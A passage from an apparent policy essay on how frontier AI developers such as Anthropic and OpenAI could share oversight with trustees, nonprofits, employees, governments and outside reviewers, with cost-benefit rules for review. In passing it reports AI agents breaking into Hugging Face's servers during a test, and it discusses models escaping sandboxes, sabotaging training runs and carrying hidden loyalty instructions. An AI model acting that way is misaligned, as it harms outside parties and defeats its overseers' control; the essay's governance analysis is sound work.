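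These rules have gaps. "Financial interest" clearly covers shares, but less clearly a joint business like Accenture's. The rules apply to reviews of risk reports, so they may not cover an embedded evaluator. Anthropic must complete a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Extending the conflict rules to every outside reviewer and naming commercial partnerships in them would be an easy improvement.

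Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would select and pay the assessors, so that developers would no longer choose or directly pay their own. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year for the top companies at 2025 levels. If a reviewer costs $500,000 a year, $50 million would pay for 100 reviewers, at least twice METR's full-time staff.

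A pooled fund removes the direct link between publishing a bad report and losing a client. But while contributions remain voluntary, companies that dislike the results can leave, and the fund's managers will know that. Philanthropic funding avoids this threat. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But donors can also lose interest, and some may have views about what the reviewers should find.

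Having a third party assign reviewers might help more than changing who pays them, because it also reduces the pressure on unpaid reviewers who want to be invited back. Random assignment isn't practical for the most difficult reviews, because only a few organisations are qualified to do them, but someone other than the developer could still choose the reviewer. The developer should be able to object to a reviewer on security grounds, with written reasons. In the ten-reviewer example, a company that could reject one random choice without giving a reason would raise its chance of getting a lenient reviewer from 20% to 36%.

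### Later jobs and long relationships

Reviewers who hope to work for the company later have a reason to be gentle in their reviews. A cooling-off period, during which they can't take a job there, reduces this temptation. A ban on joining a competitor protects the company's secrets but doesn't make reviewers more independent. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in the protocols it published with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

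Cooling-off periods also make the work less attractive, and AI companies can pay far more than nonprofits. Evaluators might have to pay people during the waiting period, which a common fund could cover. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set time, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must. Rotating everyone at once would lose knowledge that took months to build, so replacing part of a team each year would be better.

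### Redactions that readers can see

Disclosing redactions is the easiest of these remedies to adopt because it needs no new institution and reveals no secrets. Anthropic already promises to disclose each redaction in the public version of a risk report. When it commissions a full outside review, it asks the reviewer whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any relate to a disagreement with the company. Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions.

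Readers who learn that important evidence is missing still don't know what it was, so someone other than management should see the complete report and settle disputes about what to remove. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but that committee is part of OpenAI's governance. An outside arbitrator who had signed the same confidentiality agreement as the reviewers would have less reason to protect the company.

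## Who else should have a say, and with what powers?

Outside reviewers can find a fault and perhaps publish it, but someone must have the power to act on it. Outside management, the candidates for that power are trustees, a controlling nonprofit, employees, governments, rival developers and the people the technology could harm.

Each of them could hold any of four powers: to advise, to publish, to veto a particular step, or to replace the people who decide. The company can ignore advice, and publishing may embarrass the company but can't stop it from acting. Replacing the decision-makers is the greatest power but usually the slowest, so it works better for dealing with a company that keeps making bad decisions than with a model that should be switched off immediately.

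| Candidate | What they know | What they want | What they can do now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | What the company tells them, including regular briefings on tests and protections | The company's public mission; they own no shares | Advise; replace a majority of directors; veto in one special case |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | What its safety committee asks for and receives | The mission, though it also owns a large stake in the company | Veto on safety grounds; replace directors |
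| Employees | More than anyone else, including faults nobody has written down | A safe product, a good career and a high share price | Advise; publish at some personal risk; vote on limited matters at Anthropic |
| Governments | Summaries that companies must file, and results of their own tests | Safety, growth, military strength and re-election | Publish; fine; in the EU, take a model off the market |
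| Rival developers | How such systems fail, but little about this one | To win, and to avoid a disaster that discredits the industry | Advise and publish |
| The public | The harm, once it reaches them | The benefits of AI without the catastrophes | Publish, sue and vote |

Employees are the best informed, but they also tend to gain the most from a release. The public is the least informed, even though it has the best claim to a say.

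### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors have wide discretion in balancing these interests, so it matters who chooses them.

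The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five members who have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove those four directors but gives it no share of the profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public.

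The trustees can't switch off a model, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive directly either. If they learn that Anthropic is using a dangerous model on its own computers, they can advise the company to stop. If it refuses, they can ask the directors they appointed to order a halt. If those directors also refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who might agree, but the model could keep running throughout this process.

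Advance warning would help. As the forum writer loops explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the Trust has a right to advance warning of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. This is presumably meant to give the trustees time to act through their directors. An ordinary decision to start using a new model internally may not trigger a warning.

The Trust's majority on the board has also been weak, because a single vacancy was enough to end it. Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. Another of those directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops notes that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with the chief executive entitled to break ties, so for more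 than four months the Trust's directors could not have outvoted management's side.

Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and is exempt from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

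It is also unclear how much the trustees and their directors could judge for themselves. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has relevant experience in deciding when a risky product is ready. But neither man is an AI researcher, so both would depend on staff or outside reviewers to tell them when a test was misleading.

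### Who can overrule the Trust?

From the start, Anthropic allowed a supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this a "failsafe" and says the required supermajority would increase as the company's technology became more powerful.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Dissolving the Trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Any one founder can therefore block this, but if all seven agree, only a simple majority of voting shareholders is needed, rather than the supermajority required before.

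The founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, and other employees have their own class of stock that votes on a few special matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that if, for example, the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could ally against them.

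Founders and employees would both have a lot of money at stake. Each founder's holding is worth more than $20 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, which is about $44 million each, or about $17 million if that total includes the founders' holdings. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose roughly $1 million to $2 million.

According to Mowshowitz, the employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have pledged shares may worry less about the share price, although a higher price would mean more money for their charities.

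Public shareholders might not protect the Trust even if they care about safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains why by applying a theory from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to AI companies. Suppose a buyer offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by polluting. Each shareholder would prefer a clean company, but a single small holding almost never decides the outcome. So each shareholder feels little responsibility for the pollution and sells, and the buyer takes over the company. Shareholders who care about safety could vote to dissolve the Trust for the same reason.

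Dario Amodei answered such worries on the day of the listing. He promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos model in April 2026 gives his promise some support. But Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the Trust and the founders agreed about Mythos and felt they were leading the field at the time. Nobody yet knows what would happen if the Trust and the founders disagreed while a competitor was ahead.

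The power to dissolve the Trust could matter even if nobody ever uses it, because trustees who expect to lose a dispute may not start one. Some failsafe is still reasonable, because five people who choose their own successors could prove foolish or fall under somebody's influence, and nobody could otherwise remove them. Anthropic could keep the failsafe but add a waiting period and a published explanation, so that the public and governments would learn of the dispute before the Trust was dissolved.

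The founders' control eventually ends. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which that share and the employees' special shares are cancelled without payment. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The Trust would be much stronger under those rules, but Mowshowitz expects them to take effect well after the period in which Anthropic foresees the most dramatic advances in AI.

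### OpenAI's nonprofit and the two attorneys general

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the public benefit corporation that builds OpenAI's models. The company adopted this structure in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, has tracked each of them.

Three of the commitments give the nonprofit considerable power over safety:

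- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and can halt a release.

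On paper, OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's. OpenAI's committee can stop a model itself, while Anthropic's trustees have to work through the board, whose directors balance money against the mission even on safety questions. OpenAI's committee would be at level 4 of the five levels of shared oversight if it were independent of the company.

The independence of OpenAI's nonprofit is doubtful. As of September 2026, every member of its board also sat on the company's board, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but had not yet done so. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer. The nonprofit's stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion, also gives it a financial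 reason to avoid delays, although the rule that only the mission counts is supposed to address that.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that its requests for more data had held up others. He recalled no resistance from the company. This is some of the best evidence that a body above management can slow an AI company down, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

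It's less clear how the committee performs when nobody brings it a decision. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them. Nobody has disclosed whether they heard about the warnings in May and June 2026 before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". If its directors see the nonprofit that way, they may not look for problems.

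OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security". Releases clearly do. The committee's right of approval might extend to restarting a training run or using a model internally, but that depends on a contract OpenAI hasn't published.

The Not For Private Gain campaign rated OpenAI compliant on five of the 20 commitments and presumed it compliant on eight more, for which there is little public evidence either way. It rated three as potentially broken and the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. One of the three is the duty to consider only the mission, for which the campaign relies heavily on the Hugging Face incident. The incident is weak evidence of a breach, because staff can misjudge a danger without any director having thought about profit. The complaint about resources is better founded, because the company must give the nonprofit the people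 and money it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive.

The attorneys general don't review models themselves, but they meet the leaders of both organisations regularly and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. They also get 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. They are much better placed to notice the nonprofit giving away its powers than failing to use them.

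### A panel to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI

In October 2025, OpenAI also agreed with Microsoft, its investor and cloud supplier, that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's decision would affect Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's research. Previously, OpenAI's board had the power to make this judgement alone, even though OpenAI could gain financially by declaring that it had reached AGI.

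The panel is a useful example of why a company accepts an outside judge. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake and enough bargaining power to insist on one. But the panel was not set up to oversee safety. It had no power to stop a model, and OpenAI could avoid its scrutiny by never making the claim. The people who would suffer from an unsafe model have no contract like Microsoft's, so someone has to demand an outside judge on their behalf.

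### Employees

Governments will always learn about a new AI system later than the people who build it. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) concludes that those people should share control of the company. She proposes two chambers, one for investors and one for workers. Together they would choose top management, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Large German companies already give workers half the seats on their supervisory boards, but the investors choose the chair, who breaks ties.

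The proposal would give power to workers because they have the relevant knowledge, but it assumes they would use that power to resist the pursuit of profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* casts doubt on this assumption because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. It calls people with such stakes "superstakeholders", and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves from profit-seeking shareholders but not from employees and suppliers who also want profit. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, staff and Microsoft together got him reinstated.

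In Ferreras's plan, giving the workers' chamber a say in choosing the chief executive is riskier than giving it a veto. A chamber that can only block decisions does little harm to safety if its members care about money, since they will approve what the investors approve. A chamber that helps choose the chief executive could protect one whom a safety-minded board wanted to remove, as happened at OpenAI. A company could therefore adopt only the veto. It could also reserve seats in the chamber for workers who hold no shares, though there may be few of them.

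### Rival developers

Competitors understand frontier AI better than almost any regulator, and they learn from one another's failures. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because it searched after OpenAI's disclosure. Requiring developers to tell rivals promptly about serious incidents would probably be more useful than giving those rivals a vote.

Giving rivals a veto would be a bad idea, because they gain from delaying a good model just as much as a dangerous one, and companies that jointly decide when each may release a product could break competition law. They can, however, usefully accept the same limit at the same time. Altman told a *New York Times* conference that the competition was a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing, and Amodei has asked the industry to slow down together. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will accept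 outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if others do too.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival met that description, and it has said little about how it views this commitment today.

### The public, and Meta's Oversight Board as a model

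People outside the industry sometimes have evidence that the developer lacks. Hugging Face found and disclosed the attack on its systems days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Any arrangement for sharing oversight should give affected people a way to report harm to someone who can make the developer respond.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) suggest a way to give the public a more permanent voice. They belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post, so they have an interest in the Board's reputation. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and that Meta must follow its orders to restore or remove a post. The Board has also made more than 300 non-binding recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about three-quarters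 of these at least in part.

They want AI companies to create similar bodies, with funding the company can't withdraw and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms. A company could remove a member only for cause. The body would publish reasoned decisions and judge the company by standards it can't change for convenience. They find Anthropic's Trust "genuinely innovative" but criticise its secrecy, its one-year terms and the shareholders' power to override it. A trustee who needs her colleagues' votes every year is easier to push out than one with a fixed six-year term.

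A body with the capacity of Meta's Oversight Board could review most of a frontier AI developer's major decisions about training, internal use and release. The Board makes about 30 decisions a year, which is tiny beside the number of posts Meta moderates, but a frontier developer has far fewer major decisions to review.

The Oversight Board model is difficult to apply to AI because some mistakes can't be reversed. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't undo a model's escape or recover stolen weights. The Oversight Board also judges material that anyone can read, whereas an AI board would need technical evidence that the company holds. Human rights law, on which the Oversight Board relies, could help an AI board decide whether a use of AI is acceptable, but not estimate how likely a model is to break out of its sandbox. An AI board might start with less urgent,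 clearer questions, such as whether a company followed its own safety framework or had good reason to redact a finding.

### What the law adds

Most of the new laws make companies disclose more about their decisions and let them go on deciding.

| Measure | Status | Internal use | Main outside power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Covered, through summaries filed with the state | Fines |
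| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Covered if extensive | Fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed | Covered as far as the company's framework covers it | An annual audit by a third party |
| EU AI Act | Commission's powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Probably covered, with an exemption for pure research | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in the US Congress | No enforcement before external release | Barring a release |
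| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Covered by promises about internal controls | None in law |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's annual worldwide revenue, which would be roughly $1 billion for Anthropic based on its latest 12 months. Only the larger fine seems likely to change a decision about a valuable model, though a public finding that a company broke the law might hurt it more than either fine.

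The state laws rely heavily on what companies write in their own frameworks, and OpenAI's framework for legal compliance promises less than its *Preparedness Framework*. Not For Private Gain points out that the compliance framework largely covers models OpenAI deploys externally. The compliance framework also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, whereas the older *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to work with outside testers.

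The European Commission has the clearest authority to stop a developer. It can require the developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. This power is poorly suited to a model that the developer uses only internally, especially if the model runs in California. None of these governments has an equally clear power to halt a training run or an internal deployment before harm occurs.

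Two California bills from 2025 dealt with who would do the reviewing. As introduced, AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which could help a company or regulator check an auditor's record. SB 813 proposed letting the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence if later sued over harm the model caused. That defence would have given developers a strong incentive to seek review, but also to find the most lenient certifier.

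The White House Accord relies on its signatories' goodwill, because a company that broke its promises would face no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed it. The companies promise internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. These are sensible measures, and the Accord may make it awkward for a signatory to abandon them.

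### Reasons to share power

The people who decide whether to run a risk should bear its costs, and AI developers can't bear all of them. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $2 billion from a step that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times what the company would earn. But shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and the step looks profitable to them. In an ordinary industry, insurance could correct this by making the company pay for the risk in advance. But International Business Times reports that Anthropic has warned investors it may be unable to insure itself against a catastrophic AI incident.

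Developers can reply that a catastrophe would hurt their leaders and staff too. Amodei also argues that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave authoritarian states to build it, so outsiders can also lose from too much caution. Both points are true, but a person can sincerely fear a disaster and still underestimate its probability when $20 billion depends on the estimate. Since outsiders can lose from caution as well as from risk, there is also reason to ask them which they prefer.

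A second argument is about legitimacy. Even a company that judged every risk correctly would be choosing how much danger other people should accept, and nobody elected it to do that. Voting doesn't make a risk estimate more accurate, but experts can estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster while elected or representative bodies decide what chance is tolerable. Societies already divide the decision this way for dams and nuclear plants.

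The third argument is about concentrated power. Rulers and tycoons who wanted to do something terrible have usually needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and some of them refused. Very capable AI could do the same work without refusing, so whoever controlled its instructions might not need anyone's consent. Anthropic's founders hold their special share jointly, and OpenAI's nonprofit can remove directors, so neither company has given one person formal control. However, an executive with enough technical access might be able to control the AI's instructions without formal authority.

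The danger comes from what a company does with a model it keeps, so a veto over releases would do little to prevent it. It would be more useful to require several people to approve any change to the model's goals, and to let someone outside the company check for hidden instructions that make the model loyal to one person.

### Reasons to be careful

Every additional veto can cause delay. If a safe model would do $1 billion of good each month, holding it back for two months costs $2 billion. The delay is still worthwhile if the extra review has more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing a $10 trillion disaster. For a routine update the chance is probably far lower, so a veto should cover only the few steps that could lead to such a disaster. It should also have a deadline, counted from when the company has handed over all the evidence, because otherwise the company could win approval by stalling.

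Sharing power also means sharing secrets, though a party that can stop a model needs to see only the evidence about it and doesn't need a copy. Capture, where overseers come to serve the company's interests, is harder to prevent. OpenAI's newest directors run businesses that buy its products, and a regulator's staff may hope to work for the companies they regulate. Giving powers to several parties who depend on different people for their money and jobs helps, because a company would then have to win over all of them.

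When a company and a regulator share a decision, it can be hard to hold either responsible for a disaster. The company could blame the regulator for approving the step, and the regulator could blame the company for the evidence it supplied. The best protection is to require approval before the developer goes ahead, but keep the developer fully liable for any harm. SB 813 would have weakened that liability by creating a legal defence for certified models.

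The most serious objection to a government veto is political misuse, and some people think a veto would be more dangerous in a government's hands than in a company's. A company can withhold its product, but a government also has police, prosecutors and an army. In early 2026 Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Talks broke down in February, and the US government designated the company a "supply chain risk to national security", NPR reports. If the same government had held a veto over Anthropic's next model, it could have offered approval in exchange for the uses Anthropic had refused. It might also have approved a dangerous model from a more compliant company.

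Supporters of public oversight can answer that the dispute happened without any such veto. Governments can already pressure a company through contracts, export rules and blacklists, and a law specifying when officials may intervene could restrain them. Voters can also remove a government, but nobody outside Anthropic can remove its founders. These are good points, but such a law would only work if officials obeyed the courts, and elections come years apart.

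Separating the power to stop a model from the power to use it can reduce much of the danger. A safety agency could have authority to halt a specific step for 30 days, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, and would need new evidence to extend the halt. It would have no authority to demand a copy of the model, change the model's behaviour or order a company to serve a customer, and it would sit outside the military and intelligence services. The agency could still be too timid, particularly if its government wanted to win a race with another country, so its approval should never cancel a veto that trustees or a nonprofit already hold.

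## When is internal review enough, and when should outside oversight be added?

A frontier developer makes far more decisions than outsiders could review, and most of them couldn't hurt anyone outside the company. Five questions help to pick out the ones that could:

1. Who bears the loss if the decision is wrong?
2. Can the company undo the step in time?
3. Do its reviewers share a blind spot or an interest?
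4. Can outsiders check the decision later?
5. Is there time for an outside review?

### Using the five questions

A company that wastes $50 million on a failed training run bears the loss itself, so it has good reason to check its own plans. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no say in the test that led OpenAI's agents to break into its servers. Legal liability can move some of the loss back to the company that caused it. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November 2026 that would keep developers liable for harm even if they had met every new safety requirement. Liability is still weakest for the largest losses, because no company could pay them.

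Whether a company can undo a step depends on how soon it notices the damage. Anthropic writes in its policy that irreversible sabotage by an AI model "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage. Staff who discover within a week that a model has corrupted a training run can go back to a saved version, but if they discover it three generations later, every model since then may have learned from the corrupted one. A company with poor monitoring should therefore treat more of its steps as irreversible.

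When internal reviewers all miss the same problems, new tests can reveal them, even if an employee runs the tests. But when the reviewers all profit from approval, someone without a stake in the decision needs to judge the evidence.

Past surprises are one sign that a company has a blind spot. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

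A company can often make a decision on its own if outsiders can check it later, because its managers know that someone will look. Those outsiders need complete records and permission to publish. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research came from the company's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that number. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If a later check would be this difficult, outsiders should be involved before the decision.

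If a step can't wait for outside review, outsiders should usually still review it afterwards. For example, if someone is exploiting a hole in a model's safeguards, staff should close it immediately and let outsiders examine the repair later. Starting a risky step is rarely that urgent, and a release date the company chose for itself doesn't count as an emergency.

The first four answers point to one of the five levels of shared oversight:

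| Situation | Lowest suitable level |
|---|---|
| Any loss would be small or fall mainly on the company | 1. Internal review only |
| Others could suffer a serious loss, the company could undo the step in time, and its reviewers may share a blind spot | 2. Some evidence from outsiders |
| The same, but the reviewers also gain from approval | 3. Outside review with published findings |
| Others could suffer a serious loss that nobody could undo | 4. An outside party with stop authority |
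| The same, and outsiders couldn't properly check the decision later | 5. A joint decision |

People will disagree about what counts as a serious loss, so it's better to settle that before a particular product depends on the answer.

### When is outside review worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the cost of an outside review with the losses it would prevent. Let r be the chance that a step is unsafe and passes internal review anyway. Let d be the share of such steps that outsiders would catch, L the loss from an unsafe step, and K the full cost of the outside review. The review is worth adding when

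r × d × L > K

Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.005, d is 0.5, L is $10 billion and K is $10 million. The review then prevents an average loss of $25 million, which is 2.5 times its cost. But a developer that would bear only a tenth of the loss values the benefit at $2.5 million and declines the review. It would have to bear at least 40% of the loss to choose the review out of self-interest. This is the main reason not to leave the choice to the developer, even if its managers are honest and calculate correctly.

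An outside review can cost more than it is worth if the reviewers have poor access. If they could see so little that they caught only one unsafe step in ten, the benefit would fall to $5 million, half the review's cost.

K has to include the cost of delay as well as the reviewers' fees. If the same review delayed a product worth $100 million a month by one month, K would be $110 million, and the review would be worthwhile only if an unsafe step could do more than $44 billion of damage. A company can avoid most of the cost of delay by letting outside reviewers start while its engineers are still building the product.

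The rule's biggest weakness is that nobody knows r. In the illustration, outside review is worth adding when r is above 0.002. To show from experience, with 95% confidence, that r is lower than that, a company would need to have made about 1,500 similar decisions without a failure. No developer has made that many major decisions about frontier models, and earlier decisions concerned weaker models anyway.

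The problem is worse for catastrophes. Suppose the possible loss is $10 trillion. If r is one in a million, the review prevents an average loss of $5 million, which is less than its $10 million cost. If r is one in 100,000, it prevents an average loss of $50 million, five times its cost. No test of a frontier model can distinguish between those two probabilities, so the company could justify either decision by guessing r.

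Averages are also a poor guide to losses that nobody can repair. A company can pay for an ordinary loss out of later profits, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to pay. If a developer takes 100 steps and each has a 0.5% chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one disaster is 39%. Outside reviewers who catch half of the unsafe steps reduce it to 22%, which is much lower but still alarming. For risks like these, it is more useful to ask whether the company should take so many of the steps than who should review them.

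The rule also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) made this point about building on wild land. If you wait, you can still build next year, when you may know more, but you can't restore the wilderness once you've built on it. An AI developer that waits six months may have a better test for deception by then.

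The cost rule is therefore most useful for routine decisions with limited losses. When the loss could be irreversible and nobody can show that r is low, the company should add outside review without waiting for a calculation.

### Triggers already written down

Anthropic requires a full outside review when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant.

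The redaction condition makes sense, because readers who can see all the important evidence can check the report themselves. But the trigger doesn't depend on whether the company can undo the step, and the review comes late. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the executives have normally approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust review a report, and may require this later.

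The capability condition became harder to interpret in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the company's threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But the duty to get an outside review depends on a report covering a model that crosses the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that the duty hasn't started yet.

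A single cut-off also makes small differences matter too much. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of progress. METR calculated that figures in the company's private August report implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July, and it admits that the definition has been hard to apply. In its policy, the company suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements, which would make the exact position of the last one less important.

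The Trust's power to request a review, which the trustees gained in April 2026, avoids the measurement problem only if they use it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz notes that the trustees had not requested a review of that report and says he would request one next time.

By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes outside evaluation the default. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its models, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. The two main exceptions are for a company whose model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and for a company that made a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it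 could excuse a company from outside review of a model that few people know how to test.

The European code requires a company to explain why it doesn't need outside reviewers, while Anthropic's policy requires them only after the company has concluded that two conditions hold. When it's unclear whether a model needs outside review, the European default leads to more reviews. The Illinois law is simpler because it requires an audit every year, whatever the company has built. That makes the audit hard to avoid, but a company may go through several generations of models between audits.

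None of these triggers requires outside review before a large training run or a risky internal use begins, but Amodei's proposed legislation would. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei wants companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Mathur reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and that regulators could block training, internal use or release.

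### Dangerous biology

The United States has tried dividing dangerous biological research between internal and outside review. Under a 2024 federal policy, researchers first checked whether a proposed experiment fell into one of two categories, and a review committee at their institution confirmed the answer. The first category covered work with certain dangerous agents and toxins if the work might, for example, make them more harmful or resistant to treatment. The institution and the funding agency oversaw these experiments. The second category covered work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic, which could also need department-level federal review.

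This division fits the five questions well. A pandemic would kill people far from the laboratory, nobody could recall the pathogen once it escaped, and the scientists want to do their experiment. The policy left most of biology alone and gave outsiders the largest role in the experiments that could do the most harm.

The 2024 policy may no longer describe what laboratories must do. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days and agencies to suspend funding for the most dangerous experiments in the meantime. The policy is therefore more useful as an example of how to divide oversight than as a statement of current law.

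An earlier federal framework, from 2017, shows how such a division can fail. Department-level reviewers relied on the funding agency to refer projects, and they received only a handful in the first several years. In 2023 a federal advisory board concluded that the definition of research needing review was too narrow. AI developers could avoid outside review in the same way if their own staff decided which models to refer, so outsiders should be able to start a review themselves.

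Deciding what to refer for outside review may be harder in AI than in biology. A biologist usually knows which pathogen a proposal involves and can often say what the experiment might do to it, but an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly because of bad readings from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft in 2017.

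The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. It authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work on its behalf, so Boeing paid the people who certified parts of its own design. When Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible undue pressure, according to a 2020 US House committee report.

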